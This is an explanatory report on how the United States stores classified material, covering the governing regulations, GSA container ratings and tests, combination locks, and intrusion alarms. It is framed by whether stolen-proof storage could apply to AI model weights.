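# How the United States stores classified material, and whether AI model weights could be stored the same way

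## What the storage rules cover and who writes them

The United States government stores classified information (information whose disclosure, in an authorized official's judgment, would damage national security) under common federal rules. The rules apply when nobody with permission to see the material is looking after it, such as when papers, disks or a prototype are left overnight. They combine a tested container or a specially built room with a way to detect intruders and a deadline for people to arrive after an alarm. They apply to federal agencies and, through a parallel regulation, to private companies that do classified work. Fisher (2026), in *Modernizing the Secure Area*, put the number of secure areas in the private sector at more than ten thousand, many of which look like ordinary offices apart from the unusual locks, heavy doors and absence of phones.

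Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Foreign governments might try to steal weights, so people ask whether the rules for state secrets would suit them. Lawfare noted that one aim of President Trump's AI order of June 2, 2026 is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

### Three levels, defined by damage

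How strictly an agency must store something depends first on its classification level. Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set three levels according to the harm that an official could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure:

- Confidential: damage to the national security.
- Secret: serious damage.
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage.

The order sets no numerical thresholds for "serious" or "exceptionally grave" damage. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level when in significant doubt between two. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, called the phrase "damage to the national security" vague and urged Congress to have an interagency task force define it strictly. Harper is concerned about excessive secrecy, but the vagueness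 also affects storage, because an official's choice between "serious" and "exceptionally grave" determines which locks, alarms and guards an agency must pay for.

Besides being potentially harmful if disclosed, information must meet two conditions to be classified. The government must own it, control it, or have produced or commissioned it, and it must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology, and scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security. An AI company's weights might easily count as technological matters of this kind. But weights that a company trained for its own purposes, and that the government neither commissioned nor controls, do not meet the first condition, however harmful their theft would be. The storage rules apply to such weights only if the government extends the rules to them or the company adopts the rules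 voluntarily.

### From the president's order to the label on the safe

Executive Order 13526 is the top-level rule in the system. Harper pointed out that classification rests almost exclusively on presidential orders like this one, and that the most notable exception is nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A president can therefore rewrite most of the system without asking Congress.

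The order itself contains little about physical security. Obama left the detail to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), a part of the National Archives that dates from the 1970s. Its director, Michael Thomas, called it "the referee" at a meeting in March 2026, according to a transcript from NISPPAC (2026), the advisory committee on security at government contractors. ISOO's directive is part 2001 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR part 2001). According to *Classified National Security Information* (2010) in the eCFR, the code's online edition, the directive binds every executive agency, every military department and any other executive branch body that comes to hold classified information. It applies to information in any form, so a Secret file on a disk needs protection as much as a Secret memo on paper.

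The storage rules are binding, but an agency head may adopt alternative measures when operations demand it, after weighing the value of the information, the threats, the vulnerabilities, and the benefits of countermeasures against their cost. The alternative must still "reasonably deter and detect" loss or disclosure. Unless the arrangement is temporary and one-off, the agency must document it and send the description to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). The exception does not cover foreign government information.

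ISOO leaves the design of safes to the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing and property. According to ISOO's (2026) notice of August 31, GSA chairs the Interagency Advisory Committee on Security Equipment, which develops the equipment standards, and uses it to coordinate with the agencies that originate classified information. Each kind of equipment has its own federal specification, such as AA-F-358 for filing cabinets, AA-D-600 for vault doors and FF-L-2740 for electromechanical combination locks. Most specifications come with a qualified products list of the models an agency may buy.

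Some of these documents are much older than others. The DoD Lock Program's *Federal Specifications and Qualified Products Lists (QPL)* dates the current filing cabinet specification to February 2023 and the basic specification for map and plan cabinets to June 2001, though GSA amended the latter in 2015. The product lists for both are dated April 1, 2026.

Every piece of equipment that stores classified information must carry GSA's approval label, and GSA can withdraw approval from equipment already in use. It is now doing so for containers and vault doors with the black labels used from 1954 to 1989. GSA says this equipment has outlived its expected life and can fail from wear and breakage. The last of the containers must be phased out by October 2028 and the last of the vault doors by October 2035.

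#### Contractors

Private companies follow a separate regulation, 32 CFR part 117. The Defense Department issued it in December 2020 as the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*, turning an existing manual into a regulation. It covers contractors, licensees, grantees and certificate holders that receive or develop classified information. Its storage rules mostly refer back to ISOO's directive. The eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information* lets contractors store classified material in the same three places as agencies. The regulation also adds some duties, such as a check at the end of each working day that staff have secured all classified material. The federal agency that supervises a company's security must approve the storage before the company can use it.

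#### Intelligence facilities

Some intelligence is restricted beyond its classification level. Agencies call it sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, and share it only with people admitted to a particular compartment. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 705, lets people store, process, use or discuss SCI only inside an accredited facility, called a SCIF. The directive is a few pages long, and the construction details are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), now at version 1.5.1.

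Some SCIFs now in use must lack full radio shielding, although Fisher, who manages facilities security at Honeywell Aerospace, described a finished SCIF as essentially a Faraday cage, a shell that stops radio signals from escaping. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) expected that many existing facilities, perhaps most, would need a complete rebuild to meet a radio shielding requirement.

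#### What is still in force

The main documents were all still in force in late 2026. ISOO's list of notices, which runs to November 4, 2026, includes no replacement for Executive Order 13526 or part 2001, and the August notice on security equipment cites both as current authority. Part 117 was still in the federal code in July, and ODNI still lists ICD 705 among its directives. The rules for contractors may change, since Thomas told the March meeting that ISOO was preparing consolidated recommendations for reforming their security program.

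The SCIF rules are less settled, and published accounts of them disagree. ICD 705 originally let an older SCIF keep operating under the requirements in force when it was last accredited. According to Fisher, the Director of National Intelligence ended that exemption in January 2025 and gave all such facilities until the end of 2028 to comply with the directive. Stolley and colleagues, lawyers writing for landlords and contractors, reported a larger change, an overhaul of ICD 705 itself with new shielding requirements. But Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), a real-estate firm's advice to contractors, says version 1.5.1 of the specifications, from 2021, was still in effect in mid-2026, with a revision yet to come. Stolley and colleagues may have mistaken the new deadline for a new standard. Cushman & Wakefield also reported that a memorandum of May 4, 2026 withdrew the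 requirement for compliance plans, which left contractors without a uniform deadline. Fisher was still giving the 2028 date in July.

### Where classified material may rest

Outside SCIFs, ISOO's directive permits three places of storage for Top Secret information, and the lower levels may use the same three.

The first is a GSA-approved container, a steel cabinet or safe that has passed tests against skilled attempts to open it. Some look like ordinary filing cabinets, and others are built to hold maps or computers. The second is a vault, a room built to Federal Standard 832 and closed by an approved vault door. The third is an open storage area, a room where staff may leave classified material on desks and shelves when they lock up. Fisher called the Defense Department's open storage areas the most common type of secure workspace; companies use them for meetings, computing and manufacturing,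 where the classified object may be too big for a safe.

Wherever an agency stores Top Secret material, it must add a supplemental control, such as an alarm or regular inspection. Secret material also needs one if it is kept in an open storage area, while Confidential material does not need one.

#### How to build an open storage area

A container must pass a test to get its label, but an open storage area only has to meet the short list of construction requirements in section 2001.53 of the eCFR, *Open storage areas*.

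Builders must construct the walls, floor and ceiling permanently and attach them to each other, in such a way that anyone who breaks through leaves visible evidence. The section contains no minimum thickness, no required material for the walls and no number of minutes for which they must hold out. On a plain reading, an ordinary office partition could qualify, provided that it runs all the way up to a permanent ceiling and that a hole in it would show. (Contractors whose rooms have false ceilings or raised floors must also have procedures for ensuring that these remain intact.)

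Doors must be made of wood, metal or another solid material. The entrance door must have a built-in, GSA-approved combination lock, though an agency head may allow another lock for Secret and Confidential storage in special circumstances. Staff secure all other doors from the inside with a deadbolt or a rigid bar across the door's full width, unless the agency head approves another method.

Vents and ducts need protection only if they are larger than 96 square inches in area and more than 6 inches in their smallest dimension. A duct measuring 10 inches by 10 has an area of 100 square inches, so it must have bars, a metal grill, a sound baffle or an intrusion detection system. A duct measuring 5 inches by 30 has an area of 150 square inches but needs none of these, because its narrow side is under 6 inches. The rule therefore covers openings that a person might crawl through. A cable or a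 small camera on a rod could still fit through many of the openings that need no protection.

Windows that would give a view of classified work need blinds or another covering. Windows within 18 feet of the ground must also resist forced entry, but only as well as the surrounding wall does. Inside a controlled compound, this requirement does not have to apply if the occupants seal or lock the windows shut and an intrusion detection system covers them.

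A room built exactly to section 2001.53 will show when someone has broken in. Nobody has measured how long it would keep that person out, and the time will vary a great deal from one building to the next.

### The people the rules take for granted

Containers and rooms are meant to protect classified material when no authorized person has direct control of it. During the working day, the people handling the material protect it, so the storage rules depend on other rules for choosing those people well. A person needs both a security clearance, which is the government's finding that the person is eligible for access at a given level, and a need-to-know, which means that the person requires the particular information for authorized government work. A Top Secret clearance alone does not entitle its holder to every Top Secret document.

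Storage rules address the risk from dishonest employees mainly through combinations. They require a new combination when a safe first goes into use, when a person who knows the current one no longer requires access, and when an unauthorized person may have learned it, unless other controls sufficiently limit access to the lock or the combination. Until the combination changes, a dishonest employee who knows it can open even the strongest safe in a few seconds without leaving a mark.

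At the March meeting, Thomas cited the case of Julius Rosenberg, who stole the design of the proximity fuse from Emerson Radio, which had the contract to make it. The fuse sets off a shell or missile near its target, without needing a direct hit. Thicker steel on the storage containers would have done little to stop Rosenberg, because he was working at the time as an inspector for the Army's Signal Corps and his job was to examine the goods.

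### Delay, detection and response

A storage system protects against an outsider by delaying the intruder long enough for responders to arrive. Barriers such as walls and safe doors provide the delay, and a sensor or a passing guard detects the attempt. Responders interrupt the intruder only if the delay remaining after detection is longer than their response time. If *D* is the total time needed to defeat the barriers, *E* the part of it that has already passed when the alarm goes off, and *R* the response time, the condition is *D* − *E* > *R*. Suppose that a safe takes 12 minutes to cut open and guards need 10 minutes to arrive. If the alarm goes off as the cutting starts, the guards arrive with 2 minutes to spare. If it goes off 4 minutes later, only 8 minutes of cutting remain, and the guards arrive 2 minutes too late. In an open storage area, *D* is unknown and may be small, so early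 detection and a short response time have to compensate for the weaker barriers.

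## Surreptitious, covert and forced entry: how containers are rated

An approved container, unlike an open storage area, has a tested minimum for the delay *D*. Government testers attack samples of every container model before agencies may buy it, and how long the samples must resist depends on the kind of attack. GSA recognizes three kinds, which differ in how much evidence the intruder leaves.

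### Entry, normal use and the qualified person

GSA repeats nearly the same definitions in each of its container specifications. *Cabinet, Security, Information Processing System Storage, Class 5* (2004), GSA's specification AA-C-2786 for cabinets that hold computer equipment, is typical. It defines "entry" as opening the cabinet or making a "gap, crevice or hole of any dimension" through which material can come out. Someone who drills a small hole and pulls a rolled-up page through it has therefore entered, even if the door stays locked. Taken literally, the definition doesn't cover someone who only reads a page through the hole, although the government would still have lost the secret.

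The three kinds of entry are:

- Surreptitious entry: a method that would "not be detectable during normal use or during inspection by a qualified person". GSA's examples are manipulating the lock and using radiation, as in an X-ray, to find out the combination.
- Covert entry: a method that damages the cabinet or lock, but only in ways that the intruder can repair well enough for a user not to notice in normal use. A qualified person who inspected the cabinet would notice.
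- Forced entry: a method that leaves evidence a user would readily see in normal use. The intruder does not care who finds out.

All three definitions depend on "normal use", which means dialing the combination, opening the door far enough to put something in or take it out, and locking the cabinet again. GSA assumes that a user sees and touches the top and front of the cabinet, sees but does not touch the back and sides, and neither sees nor touches the base.

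GSA does not define a "qualified person" in AA-C-2786 or in *Filing Cabinet, Security, Maps and Plans, General Filing, and Storage* (2001), the specification still in force for map cabinets. Yet the distinction between surreptitious and covert entry depends on this person's skill and equipment. If inspectors learn to recognize a trace they used to miss, a surreptitious method becomes a covert one, and containers have to resist it for minutes instead of hours. Even a covert entry goes unnoticed until someone orders an inspection.

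#### Borderline cases

GSA treats a method of entry as covert whenever the intruder needs paint or replacement parts to hide the damage from users. An intruder who drills through the front of a cabinet, removes some papers, fills the hole and paints over it has made a covert entry. If the intruder leaves the hole open, the entry is forced. An open hole in the base still counts as covert, because nobody looks at the base in normal use. A patch on the side of the cabinet only has to look right, but one on the front also has to feel right to the touch.

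An entry that involves replacing a lock part is harder to classify. If the new part is identical to the old one, even a good inspector might miss the swap, which would seem to make the entry surreptitious. GSA's rule about replacement parts classifies the entry as covert anyway. This helps manufacturers, because their cabinets then have to resist the method for only 30 man-minutes rather than 20 man-hours.

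Manipulating the dial is usually surreptitious. GSA defines manipulation as opening the lock without altering its structure or disarranging its parts, ordinarily by moving the dial. But some modern locks keep a history of their openings, which anyone standing at the cabinet can read from the display. An inspector comparing this history with the office's records might find an unexplained opening. That entry would fit none of GSA's definitions. It would not be surreptitious, because an inspection revealed it, or covert, because it caused no damage, or forced, because users would see nothing wrong.

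GSA also makes covert entry harder to hide. *AA-F-358H*, an earlier revision of the filing cabinet specification, required a textured exterior finish to make it harder for an intruder to disguise a repair. Owners also may not repaint a cabinet freely. Under *AA-F-358J*, the next revision, a ship's crew could repaint the lowest three inches of a cabinet's pedestal to prevent rust, but had to follow the federal repair standard to repaint the rest.

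### The ratings

GSA measures resistance in man-minutes and man-hours. One man-minute is one person working for one minute, so two people working for five minutes use ten man-minutes. Manufacturers now make two main classes of container. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* lists their ratings and typical contents. The weight limits apply to map cabinets.

| | Class 5 | Class 6 |
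|---|---|---|
| Surreptitious entry | 20 man-hours | 20 man-hours |
| Covert entry | 30 man-minutes | 30 man-minutes |
| Forced entry | 10 man-minutes | No requirement |
| Typical contents | Weapons, money and other valuables; sometimes classified material | Classified documents, maps, drawings and plans |
| Maximum weight per square foot of base | 250 pounds | 150 pounds |

The less evidence a method of entry leaves, the longer a container must resist it. The requirement is 20 man-hours for surreptitious entry, 30 man-minutes for covert entry and 10 man-minutes for forced entry.

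Ratings on old containers can mislead because "surreptitious" entry included covert entry before October 1990. A Class 1 cabinet from the 1970s is rated for 30 minutes against surreptitious entry, which is closer in meaning to today's rating of 30 minutes against covert entry than to today's rating of 20 hours against surreptitious entry.

The ratings have not changed in the latest specifications. According to the DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets*, cabinets built to AA-F-358K, the 2023 revision, have the same figures as the table. The Lock Program's overview gives the same Class 5 figures for computer cabinets built to AA-C-2786A, the 2020 revision. Andy Dennison, who teaches GSA's inspection course at a training company, listed changes in both revisions. In MBA USA's *The Latest Revision of AA-F-358*, he listed a version of Class 5 for ships, the removal of a design with two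 locks on a drawer, and a label with the year of manufacture. His list in MBA USA's *Revised Federal Specification for IPS Containers* included standard sizes, doors that technicians can replace on site, and new paragraphs on cooling. Neither list is complete, but neither includes a change to the kinds of entry or how testers measure them.

### Why papers need no protection against force

According to GSA's *Class 6 Filing Cabinets*, agencies may keep even Top Secret information in a Class 6 cabinet. Class 6 cabinets have no forced-entry rating, while the heavier Class 5 is typically used for guns and cash.

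GSA does not explain this choice in its specifications, but the difference between guns and papers suggests a reason. An owner who finds a cabinet broken open can't undo the theft of rifles, but can change a war plan that spies have photographed. A spy whom nobody notices is more dangerous, because the owner goes on relying on the stolen plan and the spy can come back for the next one, as a Soviet agent did in the early 1960s at an American courier vault at Orly airport, near Paris.

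The weapons cabinets support this explanation, since their ratings are the reverse of Class 6. The Lock Program's overview lists a Class 5-W, for weapons only, which must resist forced entry for ten minutes but has no covert or surreptitious rating. GSA does not authorize it for classified material. A thief gains little by opening a gun cabinet without leaving a trace, because the missing guns reveal the theft anyway.

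The argument is weaker for secrets that the owner cannot change. A government can replace a code or move an operation, but it cannot undo a foreign state's knowledge of how a weapon works. Discovering the theft of a design helps the owner do little more than find the thief and prepare for the consequences. For secrets like these, a rating against forced entry would be worth more, and agencies may choose Class 5 containers. One drawback is their weight. GSA's *Class 5 Filing Cabinets* lists a two-drawer model that is under three feet high and has a shipping weight of about 680 pounds.

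A Class 6 cabinet must still withstand half an hour's work with electric drills in the covert test, although the testers must avoid damage that they could not hide. Most map cabinets of both classes must also survive a 30-foot fall onto concrete, with 150 pounds of material inside, without releasing any of it. But GSA does not measure how long a Class 6 cabinet would last against someone willing to leave visible damage, so its *D* against force has no guaranteed minimum. Secret papers in an approved container need no alarm, so a burglar could have all night to force open a Class 6 cabinet.

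### How the testers attack a cabinet

GSA chooses the laboratory, and the manufacturer pays for the tests. The manufacturer of a map or computer cabinet sends two samples with full drawings and is not allowed to watch the attempts to break in. If a sample fails, the manufacturer may examine it and may learn the details of the failure in whatever way GSA considers safe.

The testers get enough time beforehand to study the design and work out their methods. This is sensible, since a foreign intelligence service would probably practice on a cabinet of the same model. The testers may try any number of methods, but no more than two people may work at once.

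The clock starts when the testers pick up their equipment to approach the cabinet. It keeps running while they change or repair tools they have taken out of the case, and stops only for rest and safety precautions. The ten man-minutes are therefore working time, and two intruders would need a little longer than five minutes if they had to rest.

#### Limits on tools

The tools for a single attempt at any kind of entry may weigh no more than 150 pounds. For covert and forced attempts, they must also fit into two cases of at most 1.5 cubic feet each. In effect, the limits describe two intruders carrying one heavy bag each. A GSA amendment, *Filing Cabinet, Security, Maps and Plans, General Filing and Storage* (2015), extended the volume limit to surreptitious attempts on map cabinets.

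Within these limits, testers attempting surreptitious entry may use any tools they like. For covert entry, power tools must be commercially available and run on batteries or ordinary office electricity, and drills may not exceed 5,000 revolutions per minute. Testers may modify their tools within reason, for instance by regrinding a chisel. They may use heat from one small tank of propane or butane, but not acetylene or similar hot-burning gases, electric arcs, burn bars (metal rods that burn in a stream of oxygen), other products that rely on an oxidizer, or explosives.

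In forced-entry tests of map cabinets, testers may use only non-powered tools, and *AA-F-358H* had the same restriction for filing cabinets. Surprisingly, testers may use an electric drill when they simulate an intruder who wants to hide the damage. A real burglar could use cordless power tools, which any hardware store sells, in a forced entry too. The ten man-minutes on the label of a Class 5 map cabinet describe its resistance to hand tools such as pry bars and hammers, and don't establish how long it would resist power tools.

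Under AA-C-2786, computer cabinets had to meet a tougher test than map cabinets. The standard's 2004 text has no separate rule for forced entry, so the general limits apply and testers may use drills. A computer cabinet of that generation therefore offers more resistance than a map cabinet with the same ten man-minute rating on its label.

#### What counts as failure

A single entry within the specified time, by any permitted method, is grounds for failing the cabinet. The wording leaves GSA some discretion, since an entry gives it "reason to consider" that the cabinet has failed. Testers must use repeatable methods, which should prevent one lucky blow from failing a cabinet.

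### What the ratings leave out

A rating gives a minimum time for entry under the conditions of the test. A team of four, or two people with a burn bar, could get in faster than the rated time without the rating being wrong. Less capable intruders who had never seen the inside of the cabinet might take far longer.

The tests also assume that the cabinet stays in place. Intruders who carry it away can open it elsewhere, with any tools and no time limit. GSA deals with this risk mainly through weight. Under a 2015 amendment, a map cabinet that weighs less than 250 pounds must have a means of attachment, and it keeps its approval only while it is securely mounted. The same amendment introduced a Class 6 safe for aircraft that may weigh no more than 60 pounds, which is light enough for one person to carry off easily if it isn't bolted down.

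The ratings don't cover fire either. Classes 5 and 6 lack the insulation and one-hour fire rating of Classes 1 and 2, which manufacturers stopped making decades ago. The tests also don't measure protection against an intruder who knows the combination.

### The combination lock

Much of a container's resistance to surreptitious entry depends on its lock, because a hole in the steel would leave a trace. GSA therefore has a separate standard for locks, FF-L-2740. The current revision, FF-L-2740B, is *Locks, Combination, Electromechanical* (2011), which GSA last amended in 2018.

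Locks built to FF-L-2740 replaced mechanical combination locks on most containers. In a mechanical lock, the dial turns a set of metal wheels, and the bolt can move only when all the wheels are in the right positions. The change was nearly complete when GSA issued *AA-F-358H*, which required an FF-L-2740 lock on every filing cabinet except one portable Class 6 model with carrying handles. That model could still have a lock in Group 1R of UL 768, a commercial standard.

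FF-L-2740B does not explain why GSA stopped trusting mechanical dials, but its tests suggest a reason. Testers may use machines that turn the dial automatically and computers that enhance faint signals from the lock. They also try to find the combination with radiation. Mechanical locks are exposed to all of these methods because the dial is physically connected to wheels whose positions encode the combination. A machine might be able to measure what an expert once had to feel by hand. An electronic lock can store the combination in a chip, so the movement of the dial and the shape of the metal need not reveal it.

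An FF-L-2740B lock must resist each of the following for 20 man-hours:

- manipulation, including by automatic dialing machines;
- radiological analysis;
- analysis of emanations, meaning any sounds, leftover images on the display or other signals that might help someone to open the lock.

The lock must also resist covert entry for 30 man-minutes while testers work only through the dial and the spindle behind it. The testers may bring up to 154 pounds of tools. They repeat the security tests with the lock mounted in four different positions, and they test both new locks and locks worn by thousands of openings and eight hours of continuous spinning. If anyone moves the lock's cover more than a tenth of an inch, a mechanical device must block the bolt.

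The lock must have at least a million usable combinations, each made up of no more than four numbers between 0 and 99. Three numbers are just enough, since 100 × 100 × 100 is a million. A person guessing blindly, at one attempt every ten seconds, could try 7,200 combinations in 20 hours, less than 1 percent of the total. An intruder would need information leaking from the lock to have a realistic chance, so the tests concentrate on such leaks.

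#### New risks from electronics

GSA warns in the standard that someone could alter an electronic lock's software during manufacture or transport. Manufacturers must therefore hold a Top Secret facility clearance, give GSA the source code, and supply a tool that verifies the software loaded on the lock. They may sell the locks only to the government and to buyers it has authorized.

GSA allows two styles of lock. A Style 1 lock generates its own power, for example from the turning of the dial, and cannot exchange data with any other device. A Style 2 lock may have a replaceable power source and may send data to other devices, for instance to record who opened it and when, but those devices must not be able to open it. Style 2 gives the owner better records, but someone has to secure the connection.

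Some containers still have mechanical locks. According to the DoD Lock Program's overview, contractors need not replace a working lock on a container that still has its approval label. Once the lock becomes unserviceable, its replacement must meet FF-L-2740B. So two containers with the same rating may have locks from different generations of technology. The program also still lists a separate 2005 federal specification for mechanical combination locks.

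Users can undo much of a lock's protection by choosing or recording the combination carelessly. In 2026, ISOO prohibited using "combination translator" applications to generate combinations for locks that protect classified information, according to the title of a notice in MBA USA's *Government (GSA) Security Downloads*.

### How equipment gains and loses approval

A container model that passes its tests goes onto the qualified products list for its specification. GSA's *Federal Qualified Products List of Products Qualified Under Federal Specification AA-F-363* (2026), the list for map cabinets, states that listing is not a government endorsement. The manufacturer may not change the design afterward without GSA's written permission. Under *AA-F-358H*, government inspectors also took samples from regular production from time to time and repeated the tests on them.

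GSA's container specifications provide for continual testing for as long as a model remains qualified. If testers develop a new method of entry that works "within the framework of the specification", GSA removes the model from the list, and the manufacturer must modify it and have it tested again. A new way of using explosives would not require removal under this clause, because it would fall outside that framework. The lock standard has no such limit, so GSA must remove a lock from the list if testers find any technique that affects its integrity.

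These clauses deal with the list, and therefore what agencies may buy, but they do not require anyone to remove cabinets agencies already have.

#### Fedsafes

On September 9, 2017, GSA took Class 5 filing cabinets made by Fedsafes off the qualified products list, but it did not revoke its approval of those already in use. According to the Lock Program's overview, the cabinets had repeatedly produced inconsistent results in periodic re-evaluations, and the company had failed to resolve the problems adequately. GSA confirmed in a January 2021 letter that the cabinets in use were still approved. In its August 2026 notice, ISOO again permitted agencies to keep them until the end-of-service date for their class.

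Neither the Lock Program nor ISOO identified the tests, so it is unclear whether the problem was with resistance to entry or something less serious, such as the drawers. An agency that owns a Fedsafes cabinet may lawfully rely on it, but has less reason than owners of other cabinets to believe that it would resist entry for the full ten man-minutes.

#### Black labels

GSA is phasing out black-label containers and vault doors in stages, starting with the oldest cabinets. Approval ended for Class 2 containers in October 2024 and for Classes 3 and 4 in October 2025. Class 1, 5 and 6 containers may stay in use until 2028, and vault doors until 2035.

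The phase-out applies to all containers with black labels, regardless of their age. Some manufacturers kept using black labels after 1989, and their later containers may have some of the features that newer specifications require. ISOO still includes these containers because they do not necessarily meet every requirement for a new red label. Nobody may recertify or relabel a black-label container, or repair one for classified use after a technician has had to force it open.

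Before disposing of a container, an agency must search it for forgotten papers and strip off the labels. It may then use the container as an ordinary filing cabinet, but must eventually send it straight to a steel recycler. It may not pass the container to a government program for reusing surplus property, because ISOO wants to keep these containers off the resale market. Agencies may not store classified material in containers refurbished outside GSA's purchasing system, however good the work.

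GSA is phasing out black-label containers largely for practical reasons. Many of the original manufacturers have closed and spare parts are scarce, so an office may be unable to open or repair a safe when its lock wears out. Resistance to intruders alone would not easily explain why these containers must go even if they have never failed a test, while Fedsafes cabinets stay in service despite irregular test results.

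#### Labels and repairs

A container that loses its label is no longer approved until an inspector recertifies it. According to the DoD Lock Program's *A & H Cabinets GSA-Approved Labels*, one manufacturer put reinforced paper labels on the cabinets it made between the fall of 2023 and June 2024, although AA-F-358K requires metal. The cabinets remained approved despite the paper labels, and the manufacturer offered metal replacement labels.

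Federal Standard 809, now in revision E, covers inspection, maintenance, repair and "neutralization", which means legitimately forcing a container open, usually because someone has lost the combination or the lock has failed. The owner must then protect the contents another way until a technician has repaired the container and a GSA-certified inspector has recertified it. Any modification that does not follow the standard cancels the container's approval, and the owner must remove the label. Since an amendment, GSA's *Cabinet, Security, Information Processing System Storage* (2007), GSA has required a warning about this inside the door of computer cabinets. Map cabinets carry the same warning.

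The rules about who may work on approved equipment have become stricter. *SFN Issue 31*, a newsletter from the Navy's facilities command (NAVFAC), describes the changes in revision D of the standard. Everyone who installs, services, inspects, opens or repairs the equipment must be subject to US law, and anyone doing so outside the continental United States must be a US citizen.

A legitimate repair can look very much like covert entry. In both cases, someone may drill into a cabinet, replace parts of the lock and paint over the damage. An inspector who finds a filled hole may not be able to tell from the steel alone whether a technician made it. For this reason, technicians record the maintenance of each piece of security equipment on a government form, Standard Form 89. If the record is incomplete, an inspector could mistake covert entry for an old repair.

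## Alarms, inspections and the deadline for responders

A strong container only delays an intruder, so someone must also notice the intruder and arrive before the container is opened. An agency or company can rely on an alarm, which summons people when a sensor detects someone, or on periodic inspections, in which an employee checks the storage place every few hours.

The official term for the alarm is an intrusion detection system (IDS), and it covers people as well as equipment. The Department of Defense (1997), in *Physical Security Standards*, an appendix to its information security regulation, counted guards and operating procedures as parts of the system. It divided the system's work into four phases:

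- Detection: a sensor reacts to something, such as a moving person, and signals a control unit inside the protected area.
- Communication: the control unit sends the signal over a line to a monitoring station, where it sets off a sound and a visible warning.
- Assessment: an operator at the station judges the situation and dispatches responders.
- Response: the responders find out exactly what happened and protect the area.

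The Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012) has since replaced that regulation, but alarms still work in this order. A failure in any phase defeats the whole system. For example, even a good sensor doesn't help if an operator dismisses a real alarm.

### Detecting a person in the room

Under section 117.15 of the eCFR, contractors must fit magnetic contacts to the doors and windows an intruder would probably use. In a simple contact, a magnet on the door holds a switch on the frame in place. Opening the door moves the magnet away, which releases the switch and triggers the alarm. Contractors must also place motion detectors along the probable paths from those doors and windows to the classified material.

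The motion detectors can catch someone who gets past the contacts, for instance by cutting through a wall. But whoever places the detectors has to guess which paths an intruder is likely to take. An intruder who came down through the ceiling directly above a safe might never enter the view of a detector aimed at the door.

The rules for SCIFs, the accredited facilities for compartmented intelligence, are more specific. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires sensors wherever someone could reasonably get in, including along walls shared with less protected areas, unless the official who accredits the SCIF finds that other layers of security are sufficient. Each perimeter door needs a motion sensor and a high security switch, a type of contact that is harder to defeat with a second magnet. Emergency exits must be alarmed day and night.

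The center also specifies how to test the sensors before the SCIF opens and every six months afterward. To test a motion sensor, a tester takes four steps at one step per second, pauses for three to five seconds, and takes another four. The tester repeats this throughout the SCIF and from different directions, and the alarm must go off in at least three of every four trials. The sensors have several chances to detect an intruder crossing a large room, but the test doesn't cover someone who moves much more slowly than its pace of 30 inches a second. The test for door switches is stricter, since the alarm must go off before the door has opened by more than its own thickness, which is 1¾ inches for a typical door.

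Some motion sensors combine two technologies, such as ultrasound and infrared. The center allows these only if each technology can trigger the alarm by itself. A sensor that required both to detect motion would produce fewer false alarms, but an intruder would only have to evade one of them.

#### Turning the alarm on

Motion sensors are useless while people are working in the room, so contractors must turn the alarm system on at the close of business whenever no cleared person is in the area. They must also record who turns it on and off.

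Many alarms allow a short delay for the last person to walk out. Contractors' cleared staff must stay in the immediate area until the delay ends, presumably because an intruder could otherwise slip in before the sensors became active. In SCIFs, the door alarm may also have a delay of up to 30 seconds so that an arriving employee can switch the system off.

Anyone who can switch off the alarm can defeat it without touching a sensor. In a SCIF, only people with access to compartmented intelligence may change the alarm's setting, and the control unit must be inside. The circuits that detect tampering stay on even when the motion sensors are off, so opening a sensor's cover during the working day should set off the alarm. If anyone fails to turn the system on or off properly, staff must report it to the SCIF's security manager and keep the record for two years.

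The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) supervises security at defense contractors. Its *Open Storage Approval Checklist* (2022) requires a company to state whether anyone can change the alarm control unit's status from outside the alarmed area and, if so, whether the company audits this daily.

### No sensors on the container

Contractors may not install magnetic contacts or vibration detectors on a GSA-approved container. The regulation cites Federal Standard 809, the repair standard, but gives no reason. One likely reason is that installing a sensor could require drilling a hole that wasn't there when the container was tested and approved.

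The ban usually doesn't delay detection, because sensors in the room detect an intruder earlier than a sensor on the safe would. A vibration detector on the safe reacts only once someone starts to hammer or drill, and might never react to someone patiently turning the dial. A motion detector in the room detects the same person on the way to the safe. If *D* in the condition *D* − *E* > *R* is the time needed to open the container, then *E* is zero. The responders have all of that time, plus the time the intruder spends crossing the room and unpacking tools.

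This advantage depends on the material being in a container. In an open storage area, the walls and door provide most of the delay, and the intruder has already overcome them by the time a motion detector inside the room reacts. The papers may be on a desk a few steps away. A contact on the door helps little, because it also reacts only when the door begins to open. For the time needed to break through a wall to count as time for responders, the owner would need to detect the intruder outside it, for example with a patrol or an alarmed corridor.

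The ban also means that an employee who is allowed into the room can try to open a colleague's safe during working hours, when the motion detectors are off, without setting off any alarm. A lock that records its openings might expose the employee afterward, but it would not detect a hole drilled in the side of the container.

### From the room to the monitoring station

An intruder who can't avoid the sensors may try to block their signal. The simplest method is to cut the wire. A cleverer one is to connect a device that sends the normal signal in place of the alarm.

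Line security, also called line supervision, is meant to defeat both methods. The control unit and the monitoring station exchange signals continually, so silence or an unexpected signal raises an alarm. Under the Defense Department's 1997 standards, one approved type of line used a coded signal that could not repeat for at least six months, so an intruder could not get past it by recording an hour of normal traffic and playing it back.

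SCIF alarm lines must now use encryption certified under federal standards, unless the accrediting official approves an alternative. Any alarm cable that leaves the SCIF must either carry encrypted signals or run through a closed metal pipe with permanently sealed joints. The Defense Department also requires line supervision for alarms in rooms that hold equipment for SIPRNet, its Secret-level network, according to STIG Viewer's *Vault/Secure Room Storage Standards* (2025), an online copy of part of the department's security checklist.

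Contractors who can't get line security need written authorization from their supervising agency and must have two independent means of sending the alarm, so that an intruder would have to disable both.

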